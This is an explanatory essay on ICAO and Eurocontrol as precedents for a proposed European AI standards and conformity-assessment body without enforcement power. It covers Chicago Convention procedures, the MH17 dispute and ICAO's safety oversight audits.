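# Eurocontrol and ICAO as precedents for a European AI testing body without enforcement power

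## What ICAO, Eurocontrol and the proposed AI body can and cannot order

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which governments agree on common rules for civil flying. Delegates drew up its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in 1944. ICAO began work in Montreal in 1947 and now has 193 member countries. Eurocontrol is a European body that coordinates air traffic across national borders for civil and military users. It dates from 1963 and, according to the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu, has 42 member states, plus two more countries that take part under special agreements.

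Neither ICAO nor Eurocontrol can fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Even so, airlines worldwide train their pilots and maintain their aircraft under rules that began as ICAO standards. *How ICAO works*, by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), credits those standards with letting more than 100,000 flights operate safely and reliably.

ICAO and Eurocontrol support the case for a European AI testing body that sets standards and assesses products but punishes nobody only if states and airlines complied without anyone else enforcing the rules. Both the compliance and the absence of outside enforcement are open to doubt, and the division of powers in aviation gives particular reason to question the latter.

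### Four powers that the word "regulator" runs together

A body called a regulator may write rules, check whether others follow them, issue certificates that the law requires, or punish violations. These powers are often split among several bodies, and a body can have just one of them.

Rules in technical fields are mostly standards, which are written specifications that many parties agree to meet. For example, A4 paper from any mill fits any office printer because manufacturers all cut it to 210 by 297 millimetres. An ICAO standard is a specification in an annex to the Chicago Convention. States must either apply it or formally declare that they do not, which is called filing a difference.

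Checking often means an audit, a systematic review against a list of requirements. An accountant auditing a charity can report that receipts are missing but cannot take the charity's money or close it down. ICAO has run mandatory audits of its member states since 1999.

A certificate is a document in which someone with the authority to do so attests that a person or thing meets the requirements. It has real power only where the law requires it. For example, an examiner who fails a learner driver does not punish the learner, who nevertheless may not drive alone. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The maker or an outside body carries it out, and it may end in a certificate or in the maker's own declaration. A toymaker does part of a conformity assessment by pulling a teddy bear's eyes with a set force to see whether a child could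 tear them off.

"Enforcement power" here means the legal authority to punish or stop a company or a state by means such as fines, bans, groundings and recalls.

Saviour Aquilina, who heads the aviation security department in a Maltese ministry, uses a similar division in *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (2024). Following an ICAO manual, Aquilina separates rule-making, transposition into national law, monitoring and enforcement. This scheme has no separate category for certificates, and Aquilina counts revoking a licence as enforcement, alongside fines. Certificates merit their own category for the AI question, because refusing one takes effect before anyone has broken a rule.

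Powers in European aviation are divided roughly as follows. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and a national authority is the state body that licenses and supervises aviation companies.

| | Writes rules | Checks compliance | Issues certificates the law requires | Punishes or stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Yes, for states | Yes, audits states | No | Almost never; a treaty procedure exists for disputes |
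| Eurocontrol | Once did, for member states; now helps others draft | Once monitored its own requirements; now tracks performance | No | No, but can take a member state to arbitration |
| EASA | Drafts EU rules, which the European Commission adopts | Yes, national authorities and the companies it certifies | Yes, for aircraft designs among other things | Partly: can withdraw its own certificates |
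| National authorities | Yes, within EU law where it applies | Yes, companies | Yes, for airlines, pilots and individual aircraft | Yes |

Eurocontrol fits the table least well because much of its work is providing services. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation (EUROCONTROL)* lists training staff and controlling air traffic over part of central Europe among Eurocontrol's tasks. Eurocontrol is therefore partly an operator, the term for the airlines, airports and air traffic services that authorities supervise.

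### From ICAO to the state to the operator

ICAO adopts standards but does not apply them to airlines itself. Each member state writes a standard into its own law or notifies ICAO of a difference. The national authority then applies that law to operators. It licenses and inspects them, tells them what to correct and, if they do not, fines them or takes the licence away. Making rules, licensing, inspecting and correcting are together called safety oversight. Aquilina stresses that where private companies apply the standards, the state has a duty to ensure that they comply.

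Under the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, when a captain flies a Kenyan-registered airliner from Nairobi to Paris, Kenya issues the captain's licence, or validates one from another country, and certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly. A scheduled service into France needs French permission, and French officials may search the aircraft and inspect its documents when it lands. France must recognise the Kenyan certificates as valid, provided that Kenya's requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO sets those standards, but only Kenyan or French officials can stop the captain.

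ICAO audits the government authorities responsible for supervising airlines and airports, but does not audit the airlines or airports directly. When members of the public want to know whether a particular airline is safe, ICAO refers them to the travel advisories of national or regional authorities.

Aquilina, drawing on a 2008 thesis by Jiefang Huang, attributes compliance mainly to states' common wish for a transport system that works and to "natural sanctions", meaning that a country that neglects the rules risks a disaster. This plausibly explains why governments adopt the standards, but it explains less well why an airline that is short of cash replaces a worn part on time. A likely reason is that a national authority can take away the airline's right to fly.

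### Why ICAO is intergovernmental and not supranational

An intergovernmental organisation can bind its member states only as far as they have consented by treaty, and it reaches companies and citizens through their governments. A supranational organisation can make law that applies directly inside its member states, even in a state that voted against it. When the European Union passes a regulation, for example, a company in Lisbon has to obey it without any vote in the Portuguese parliament. ICAO and Eurocontrol are both intergovernmental organisations (the industry directory ATC Network describes Eurocontrol as one), while EASA is an EU agency and works under EU law.

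The first article of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under the Convention, states undertake to keep their flight rules as close as possible to the international ones and to prosecute violators. ICAO calls interpreting and implementing its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". It does not help members of the public interpret its technical documents, and it refers questions about a country's compliance to that country's own authority.

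The one notable exception is the high seas, where no state is sovereign and the Convention makes the international rules of the air apply as they stand. Even there, states are still responsible for prosecuting violations.

ICAO cannot enlarge its governing body without its members' consent. In October 2016, states signed an amendment to raise the number of seats on the ICAO Council from 36 to 40. It needed ratification by 128 states, and ICAO (2026) announced the 128th, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026. The new seats went to Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye in November (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*). Such an amendment binds only the states that ratify it (Aquilina), so any plan to give ICAO stronger powers would need the support of the governments that would be subject to them.

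### How close ICAO comes to punishing

The UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) writes in *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* that ICAO "is not a global regulator, and has no power to police the skies". It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety. ICAO describes itself similarly in *ICAO*, a profile on the recruitment site Impactpool, and adds that Interpol is not an international police force either.

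The response to a May 2021 incident shows the division of labour between ICAO and EU leaders. A Ryanair flight from Greece to Lithuania ended up in Minsk, where an opposition journalist was among the passengers forced to leave the aircraft. ICAO said it was strongly concerned and called an urgent meeting of its Council. The plans to ban Belarusian airlines from European airspace and airports came from EU leaders, according to UNRIC.

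Still, ICAO has a little power, because the Chicago Convention's chapter on disputes between states contains penalties. If two states disagree about how to interpret or apply the Convention or its annexes and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either may ask the Council to decide. The losing side can appeal to a court or an arbitral tribunal. If the Council then finds that an airline is not conforming to a final decision, every member state has undertaken to keep that airline out of its airspace. For a state in default, the penalty is the loss of its vote. Under the treaty text that ICAO reproduces, the Assembly, the meeting of all members, "shall suspend" the vote, but under ICAO's public summary it "may suspend" it.

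On paper, the Council can trigger a worldwide ban on an airline, which member states would carry out. But only a state can start a case, and Aquilina finds that no state has ever brought one over another's failure to meet the safety standards in the annexes. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute between members on 12 May 2025, when, as ICAO announced, it found that Russia had broken international air law in the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. That case concerned the Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, rather than safety standards such as those for pilot licensing and maintenance.

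Outside a dispute, the Council can recommend that a state with serious shortcomings fix them by a deadline. If the state does not, ICAO's Secretary General reports the shortcomings to all the other members, which decide for themselves how to respond.

Eurocontrol has somewhat more power than ICAO to act against its own members. When a state fails to implement a decision of one of Eurocontrol's organs, Eurocontrol can take the dispute to the Permanent Court of Arbitration without waiting for another state to complain. Aquilina would like ICAO's Secretary General to have a comparable right to bring cases before the ICAO Council. Arbitration can produce a ruling against a government, but it gives Eurocontrol no authority over airlines.

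### The European AI body in question

The proposed European AI body, for which aviation might serve as a model, does not exist in this form. It would write technical standards for high-risk AI systems or endorse standards written by others. It would also run the conformity assessment of those systems or supervise the organisations that do. It could not fine a company or order an AI system off the market.

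The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires safeguards and an assessment before they are sold or used. The provider, in the Act's terms, is the company that develops such a system and markets it under its own name. The Act divides supervision among several kinds of organisation, including notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out outside assessments, and market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can order their withdrawal.

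The European Parliament called for a single AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019, but the Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act did not provide for one. A few months later, *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) outlined several forms that a European AI agency could take. As a coordinator, it would help national supervisors and notified bodies apply the law consistently. As an investigator, it would examine the notified bodies so that assessments are equally demanding in every country. Stix leaves open whether an investigator should also be able to issue reprimands or whether a separate institution should hold that power. Stix also stresses that checks are stronger when the agency has a legal right to internal documents than when it depends on public information and the goodwill of those it examines.

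The proposed AI body's powers would depend on whether it supervised assessments or ran them itself. If it supervised notified bodies, it would resemble ICAO, which audits national authorities, in that it would report its findings and rely on others to act. If it ran the assessments, it could refuse a certificate, which ICAO has no power to do, and its closest counterpart in aviation would be EASA. Where the law required that certificate, a provider without one could not lawfully sell its system, even if it had not been fined. The refusal would be effective, however, only if another authority stopped providers who sold their systems anyway.

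Withdrawing a certificate is harder to classify. An airline that loses its certificate is in effect grounded, so it makes sense that Aquilina groups revocation with fines. An AI body that could withdraw certificates might therefore have some enforcement power, even if it were not called that. How much would depend on whether the law required a certificate only for new sales or also for the continued use of systems that customers already have.

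In either form, the body would work alongside authorities that can punish. If a provider in Munich ignored the body's findings, a German authority could still order its AI system off the market, much as an airline that ignores an ICAO standard must answer to the authority that licensed it.

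## How an ICAO standard becomes a rule that airlines must follow

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board, and searchers first looked in the wrong sea. ICAO had no standard at the time requiring airlines to track their aircraft over the ocean, and it began writing one.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
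|---|---|---|
| MH370 disappears | 8 March 2014 | |
| ICAO holds a special meeting on flight tracking, and an expert working group takes up the subject | May 2014 | 2 months |
| A safety conference of member states recommends a tracking standard | February 2015 | 9 months |
| After states have commented on a draft, the ICAO Council adopts the standard | November 2015 | 9 months |
| The EU adopts its own tracking rule, Commission Regulation 2015/2338 | 11 December 2015 | 1 month |
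| The ICAO standard begins to apply | 8 November 2018 | 35 months |
| The EU's deadline for airlines passes | 16 December 2018 | 5 weeks |

ICAO adopted the standard 18 months after the first meeting, somewhat faster than its stated average of two years. The longest wait came after the vote, because states needed time to change their rules and airlines to install equipment and train staff. An airline in Lisbon has to track its aircraft because of the EU regulation, which its national authority can enforce, not because of the ICAO annex.

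The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which the Supreme Court of the Philippines publishes in its original wording, sets out the procedure for amending its annexes. The Council appoints technical experts nominated by states to the Air Navigation Commission, which considers changes to the annexes and recommends them to the Council. The Commission can set up technical subgroups, which any member state may join, and in practice panels of specialists do much of the drafting. ICAO then asks all its members for written comments, although the treaty doesn't require it to send them the text until after the Council has voted.

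### What the Council's vote does

In Article 37, states promise to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. They also give ICAO the job of adopting standards on subjects ranging from pilot licensing to aeronautical maps.

Under Article 90, the Council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt an annex and, in practice, to amend one. That meant 24 of 36 members when the Council voted on aircraft tracking, and it means 27 of 40 now. ICAO then submits the text to every member state. The text takes effect within three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. Blocking it would take objections from 97 of the 193 member states, so a government that does not respond has the same effect as one that approves.

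Amending the treaty itself is much slower, because at least two-thirds of the members have to ratify the change. The enlargement of the Council took almost ten years to be ratified. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), an official edition of the treaty, lists four amendments that the Assembly had adopted but were not yet in force. One of them only added Chinese to the languages in which the text is authentic. If every annex amendment also had to be ratified, the tracking standard might still not be in force.

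An annex contains standards, which use the word "shall", and recommended practices, which use "should" and which states may ignore without declaring a difference. The tracking amendment had one of each. Airlines *shall* obtain an automatic position report at least every 15 minutes from aircraft above 45,500 kilograms with more than 19 seats, on stretches of ocean where air traffic control receives positions less often than that. They *should* do the same for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, over land as well as sea. The EU turned part of this recommendation into law by making tracking compulsory for many of these lighter aircraft.

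ICAO's annex on safety management uses *shall* for standards and *should* for recommendations. Its provisions on national authorities appear in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers audits from 2022 to 2024. States *shall* give these authorities enough qualified staff, and they *should* take steps, such as offering adequate pay, to recruit and keep those people. A government that pays its inspectors half of what airlines offer therefore departs only from a recommendation, but it also departs from the standard if inspectors leave and the authority no longer has enough qualified staff.

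ICAO also publishes detailed operating procedures for air traffic services, which rank below its standards. States do not have to notify ICAO of differences from these procedures, according to its guidance, but they must publish any significant differences for pilots.

### Comply or declare a difference

Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds full compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. The state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. The Council must then inform every other member.

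A state can depart from an ICAO standard without anyone's approval, and it does not have to give a reason or promise to comply later. This makes it easier to agree on strict standards, since a government that cannot meet one has no need to block it. It also means that states may not all comply with a standard ICAO has adopted worldwide. EU member states cannot depart from the AI Act in this way, because it applies to them directly, though providers may choose not to follow the technical standards written under it.

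Article 12 gives states less choice over the rules of the air, which govern matters such as right of way. States must keep their own versions close to ICAO's and make sure that every aircraft on their register obeys the local rules wherever it flies. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules apply unchanged, so a state's declared difference has no effect there.

In *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, Jimena Blumenkron (2009) treats ICAO's standards as "soft law", meaning norms that states adopt less formally than a treaty. Blumenkron argues that such norms can achieve wide compliance because they are flexible, especially if someone checks compliance and publishes the results. The argument holds only if governments have a reason to care what others learn from those results, and the treaty gives them one for international flights.

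### What a state gains by meeting the minimum

Mutual recognition means that one state accepts certificates issued by another. Without it, an airline serving forty countries might need forty authorities to examine its aircraft and license its crews. Article 33 requires states to accept airworthiness certificates and crew licences from the state where an aircraft is registered, so France must accept Kenya's, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set through ICAO.

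Suppose a government licenses airline captains after fewer hours of flying than ICAO's minimum. It meets its duty under Article 38 by declaring the difference. But Article 39 requires it to write the shortfall on each captain's licence, and under Article 40 those captains may fly abroad only if each country they enter gives permission. They can still fly at home. The lower requirement therefore causes far more trouble for a country with an airline that depends on foreign airports than for one whose airlines fly only domestic routes.

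Foreign governments apply this sanction, if it is one, by withholding a privilege, so neither ICAO nor anyone else has to prove a violation or impose a fine. A government with an international airline must meet ICAO's minimum standards to have its paperwork accepted abroad.

However, this incentive has gaps. Article 33 covers aircraft and crews, so a state does not lose recognition under it for neglecting airports or accident investigations. ICAO's audit results are consistent with this, since states score highest on airworthiness and lowest on accident investigation among the eight areas audited. But this evidence is suggestive at best. ICAO notes that its audits began covering accident investigation only in 2005, six years after airworthiness, which may explain part of the difference.

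The wording of Article 33 leaves another gap because it makes recognition depend on the *requirements* under which a state issued a certificate. On a literal reading, a state could copy ICAO's requirements into its law, hardly ever inspect an aircraft, and still have its certificates recognized.

Article 33 also does not specify who decides whether a country's requirements meet the minimum. If French officials doubt another country's requirements, they make their own judgment, and the other country can negotiate or bring a dispute. Governments can therefore run their own checks on foreign aviation authorities, and some have used this freedom to ban airlines.

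Leasing complicates matters further because airlines often fly aircraft registered in another country. A later addition to the treaty, Article 83 bis, lets the country of registration transfer supervision to the airline's home country. Other states that have ratified the article should then accept the home country's certificates instead of those from the country of registration. ICAO reports that most of the ratifying states that have trouble applying the article have not changed their laws to allow this. It warns that confusion over who supervises these aircraft adds to the safety risk.

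### How well declaration works

If Article 38 worked as intended, anyone could tell which standards a country follows by looking up its declared differences. But in the 2022–2024 audits, only just over 60 per cent of the states audited had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them, slightly more than in the previous three years. When a state without such a system has declared nothing, it may be complying fully or it may never have compared its rules with ICAO's.

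Pilots are less well informed than ICAO about where states depart from its standards. Each state must list its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook for airlines and crews, but about 80 per cent of states have difficulty identifying and publishing them. ICAO points out that airlines are nevertheless responsible for knowing where local procedures differ from international ones. A foreign crew can consult the handbook and still miss an important difference because the state failed to list it.

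Many states also struggle to keep their rules current. ICAO found that a third lacked comprehensive procedures for amending their aviation laws or regulations in good time after a change to an annex. Some had no clear process for handling the letters in which ICAO announces amendments. Others had not set realistic deadlines or had failed to bring together the necessary lawyers and engineers. Adopting another country's regulations helps at first, but 35 per cent of the states that had done so had no full process for updating them when the annexes changed.

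ICAO attributes states' failure to report differences from its standards mostly to a lack of capacity. Comparing national rules with the annexes takes people who understand both, and many authorities have too few of them. ICAO also concedes that the complexity and wording of its own provisions can make differences hard to identify. Some states have sound procedures on paper but do not follow them. An online system has made filing differences easier, and ICAO reports that its use is growing, but only 43 per cent of states used it in the period. These failures look more like administrative weakness than defiance, though the record would look much the same if some governments were choosing not to disclose their shortcomings.

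Even an up-to-date national rule may not apply to every airline, because authorities can grant exemptions. In 35 per cent of states, the auditors found problems with how authorities grant them, commonly a failure to set criteria or to review the risks properly.

The aircraft tracking standard shows that a Council vote and a deadline do not by themselves put the required systems in place. Years after the standard began to apply, a third of states had not made sure that their airlines had proper systems for controlling flights, a category that includes tracking aircraft and locating them in distress. Some of these states may have tracking in order and fall short in other parts of this category.

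All these figures describe whether states have working systems. They do not reveal how many differences go undeclared, or how dangerous those differences are.

### The treaty's own penalties

The Council decides disputes between states under Article 84, and a Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Court appeals now go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which replaced the court named in the treaty. The penalties already described are in Article 87 (for airlines) and Article 88 (for states).

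Under Article 86, a Council decision on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention normally stays in force during an appeal. Appealing any other Council decision suspends it until the court or tribunal rules. A government that loses a case about its own conduct can therefore postpone the consequences for years by appealing.

States have seldom used the procedure. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in the MH17 case, 78 years after ICAO began work, so until then there was no such ruling for either penalty to enforce. Earlier cases ended before that stage or stalled over whether the Council had jurisdiction. In July 2020 the ICJ decided two nearly identical appeals over restrictions that Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had imposed on Qatar's aviation. A case note, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, says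 this was only the second time the Court had heard an appeal from the Council.

The early stages of a case can be slow. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran over the use of weapons against a civil aircraft, and after more than a year the parties were still arguing about whether it could go ahead. In March 2024, according to Iran's application to the Court (ICJ, 2025), the Council gave Iran twelve weeks to file its defence, and it later added three more. In June, Iran instead raised a preliminary objection. ICAO sent out the Council's decision on the objection in April 2025, and Iran appealed within a week.

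### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. An international investigation team traced the launcher to a Russian army unit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council under Article 3 bis, a later addition to the Chicago Convention that prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft.

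Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, the Malaysian news agency Bernama reports. The Council continued without it and found against it on 12 May 2025. In its written decision of 30 June, the Council ordered the three governments to immediately begin negotiating in good faith on reparations, but did not set a sum. Australia and the Netherlands had asked it to supervise the talks as well as order them.

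Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia wants the Court to declare the decision void. Its main argument is that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war, and that the Council therefore had no power to hear the case. It also disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the finding that Russia was responsible.

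The Council had considered Article 89 and accepted that military operations do not breach Article 3 bis if they comply with international humanitarian law, according to a passage quoted in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026). Pezzano, a scholar of international law, goes further and argues that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot use Article 89 to escape its duties. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because Russia's legal status as the aggressor in eastern Ukraine is less clear for 2014 than for the invasion of 2022.

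In November 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that the Council's decision was frozen and that the case had moved on to the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Прайм (Prime). The ministry has an obvious interest in playing down the ruling, but Article 86 does suspend the Council's decision during the appeal. The order to negotiate therefore has no legal force for now, more than twelve years after the missile struck.

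Even if the Court upholds the decision, the treaty gives ICAO few ways to enforce it. Article 87 applies to airlines, while this case concerns the conduct of a state. The remaining penalty is the loss of Russia's vote, which would matter less than it once did because Russia no longer sits on the Council. Russia failed to win a seat in 2022 and 2025 and did not stand in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН (UNN), in *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). Ukraine's foreign ministry called this a success for the policy of isolating Russia. The MH17 ruling alone can hardly explain Russia's absence from the Council, because the first defeat came nearly three years before the ruling.

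MH17 is an extreme test. Russia was asked to accept responsibility for 298 deaths while fighting a war against Ukraine, and it might have defied even a body with far stronger powers. A government told to tighten its pilot licensing would have much less reason to resist, and its airlines would risk losing foreign routes. Still, the case shows that the losing state can stall a formal Council ruling, which then depends on other governments for any practical effect.

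## How ICAO audits national aviation authorities

ICAO cannot judge how well states apply its standards from the number of differences they declare, because many states declare too few. Blumenkron recounts that the ICAO Assembly complained about this as early as 1953 and repeated the complaint for decades. For most of that time ICAO only asked governments to report more diligently, but in 1994 it began checking compliance itself.

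### From confidential advice to published results

ICAO's first scheme was voluntary, and it assessed only states that asked. It kept the findings confidential and covered only crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. Blumenkron writes that the 45 assessments showed an "alarming gap" between what states had told ICAO and how far they complied. The states that volunteered may not have been typical, since weak authorities have the most to gain from outside advice, but the gap strengthened the case for auditing every state.

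In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for regular, mandatory audits. ICAO's Assembly agreed in October 1998, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) began on 1 January 1999. The audits are not fully mandatory, because each state signs a memorandum of understanding with ICAO about them and so still has to agree to receive the auditors.

States took longer to accept publication of the audit findings. In 1998, European and North American governments wanted ICAO to release enough detail for other states to form their own opinion of an audited state. A group of 53 African states supported mandatory audits but maintained that the findings were confidential. The Assembly settled on "greater transparency" without defining it, and urged states to use the results only for safety purposes.

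ICAO then widened access to the results in stages. In 2001 it agreed to give member states a regional analysis of the findings on a password-protected website, and in 2002 it added summary reports on individual states. After 153 follow-up visits, ICAO reported in 2004 that 36 states had not made appropriate progress with the corrections they had promised, and European governments responded by calling for disclosure of the full reports. In 2005, 713 passengers died in accidents on scheduled flights, up from 203 the year before. The increase prompted another conference of aviation chiefs in March 2006, which agreed to let the public see audit results.

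The agreement was a compromise that let each state publish either a full report or a one-page chart of its scores, from 1 to 10, on eight aspects of oversight, according to AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. By mid-2008 every member state had consented to publish something. But of the 28 states whose results from the latest round were online, only half had posted the full report, and another 47 had agreed to post only the chart. Cameroon, Gambia and Greece had released full summary reports in the previous round but now chose the chart. But Indonesia posted all 272 pages of its report even though it had done worse than the world average.

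ICAO now publishes audit results on an interactive web page, and other governments can also read the detailed findings. It discloses less about its separate audits of aviation security, which cover matters such as passenger screening. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, member states receive two charts on each audited state through a secure website.

In 2005 ICAO expanded its safety audits from three annexes to all those that deal with safety, and it aimed to audit every member at least once over the next six years, at a rate of about 40 a year. Since January 2013 it has used "continuous monitoring", in which states file information online between audits and ICAO decides where to send auditors according to risk. ICAO expected this to make better use of its resources and spare states repetitive audits. But full audits have become rare. ICAO (2025)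 counted 36 from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. At that rate, it would take 16 years to audit all 193 members once.

### From selection to correction

ICAO chooses which states to audit based on their previous results, how much aviation activity they have and how far they have corrected known problems. It also tries to balance the audits across regions. Each June it gives states a provisional plan for the following year, and states can also request a visit.

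Before the visit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activities and a checklist comparing its rules with the annexes. Most full audits from 2022 to 2024 lasted 13 days, while those of China and the United States lasted 15. ICAO has a roster of 114 qualified auditors and experts, and 31 states and EASA have lent it people for short periods. An auditor may therefore work for another national authority that ICAO also audits.

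The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one of eight audit areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and airports. Each also tests one of eight "critical elements", the functions that ICAO considers essential to safety oversight. Five of these cover what a state sets up: a basic aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three are the authority's practical work of licensing operators, inspecting them, and getting safety problems resolved.

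Singh's *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a training presentation from ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, reproduces several of the questions. Question 7.247 is whether the state ensures quality control of its instrument flight procedures, including a check for obstacles. Instrument flight procedures are published flight paths that pilots follow by instruments, for example to approach a runway in cloud. A regulation requiring the check is not enough to satisfy the auditors, who also read the flight validation reports, verify that the path leaves enough clearance, and look for a list of the relevant obstacles.

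The state has to prove that it complies. ICAO explains that if it cannot obtain enough evidence, it marks the question "not satisfactory" and issues a finding. An authority that does its job but keeps poor records can therefore receive a finding. ICAO can also issue a finding because a state has not applied its guidance material, which, unlike a standard, is not binding, so a finding does not always mean that the state has breached the Chicago Convention.

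The state must then submit a corrective action plan. Singh lists six criteria for a good one, among them that it deals with the whole problem, names who will do what, and sets a realistic timetable. ICAO follows progress online and closes a finding only after the state has resolved every deficiency it describes and ICAO has verified the evidence. Experts at ICAO's headquarters can check from documents whether a state has added a missing law or procedure, but ICAO generally has to send a validation mission to find out whether inspectors carry out inspections. It completed 15 of these missions and 16 off-site validations from 2022 to 2024. A state that corrects nothing pays no fine, but the finding stays on record and keeps the state's score down.

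### How the score works, and what it hides

A state's effective implementation (EI) is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily:

EI = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Not every question applies to every state. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, can skip those on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 483 of them, its EI is 483 ÷ 700 × 100 = 69 per cent. If ICAO then closes one finding, the state has 484 satisfactory answers and its EI rises by 0.14 points to 69.14 per cent.

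Every question counts the same, however dangerous the failure. Question 7.255 is whether the state requires flight procedure designers to keep their design documents, so that someone can trace and correct errors later. In the example above, a state that fails this question loses 0.14 points, the same as if nobody had checked an approach path for obstacles.

To compensate, ICAO marks the questions with a significant effect on operational safety as priority questions and scores them separately. These include the obstacle question but not the document question. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 140 of the 700 questions are priority questions. If 14 of the example state's 217 findings fall on priority questions, its priority score is 90 per cent, and if 84 do, it is 40 per cent. The overall EI is 69 per cent in both cases. ICAO tells states with a low priority score to correct their deficiencies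 urgently.

Another score covers only licensing, inspection and the resolution of safety problems. A state with good laws but few inspections will do worse on this score than on its overall EI.

Neither of these extra scores reflects partial progress. A state that has fixed four of the five deficiencies in a finding gets the same unsatisfactory answer as a state that has fixed none. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because ICAO recalculates every EI when it revises the questions, so a score can change even if nothing in the country has. ICAO set 1 July 2025 as the date after which new audits would use the 2024 edition of the questions.

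Authorities can also prepare for the audit rather than for the oversight work it assesses. In air navigation services, ICAO found that authorities often write guidance for their inspectors that mirrors the audit questions. This guidance usually does not make clear what inspectors should verify or how.

### Significant safety concerns

ICAO has a faster procedure for urgent dangers, which the Council approved in 2006. A significant safety concern (SSC) arises when a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. Singh sets out the steps:

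| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Auditors, or ICAO staff monitoring the state, find evidence of a possible SSC. During an audit, the team leader tells the state | As soon as the team discovers it |
| An ICAO committee confirms or dismisses the concern | 15 days |
| The state replies with evidence of what it has done | 15 days |
| If the committee finds this insufficient, ICAO publishes the SSC to all member states | |
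| If the state has still not resolved it, ICAO also puts it on its public website | After 90 days |
| Once the committee accepts the state's corrections, ICAO removes the SSC from both places and announces that the state has resolved it | Immediately |

A state can therefore avoid publication by fixing the problem in its first reply. Often the quickest fix is to stop the activity. In one anonymised case that Singh describes, a foreign airline had designed approach procedures for an airport in 2013 without using ICAO's criteria. The airline strongly advised the authority to survey the obstacles around the airport, but the authority did not, and the state published the procedures anyway. ICAO recommended that the state suspend all its instrument approaches until it had checked them.

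In another case, a country's own safety inspectors had repeatedly warned that inspections of its radio navigation aids were overdue. The state kept the equipment in service, and ICAO recommended switching it off until it was inspected.

From 2022 to 2024, ICAO identified 11 significant safety concerns (SSCs) and states resolved five. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018 and the other eight from 2022 to 2024, so states had resolved only three of the 11 new ones. Singh also counts nine open SSCs, seven of which concern the design of instrument flight procedures. Large authorities undergo the same audits, and ICAO's July 2024 audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration found no SSCs, according to The Air Current, which reviewed an internal staff meeting.

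Judging by these numbers, publication does not reliably bring a quick correction, although some of the SSCs may have been only a few months old. The numbers may also understate the effect of the *threat* of publication, because a state that acts fast enough never appears on the published list. In ICAO's security audits over the same three years, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO had shared them even with other governments. Some of those states may not have known about the problem until the auditors pointed it out.

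ICAO tells travellers that a significant safety concern (SSC) means the state's oversight is inadequate and "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency". This seems to conflict with the definition of an SSC, which requires an immediate safety risk. Other governments receive the full technical details and can decide for themselves whether to restrict the state's airlines.

### What the audits found

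The average EI at the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent, up from 62.47 per cent in 2014, based on the 159 states that had taken part in at least one activity under continuous monitoring. The average state therefore failed nearly a third of the questions that applied to it. ICAO's 2025 report to the Assembly gave a slightly lower average for the same date, 67.71 per cent, possibly because it covered a different group of states.

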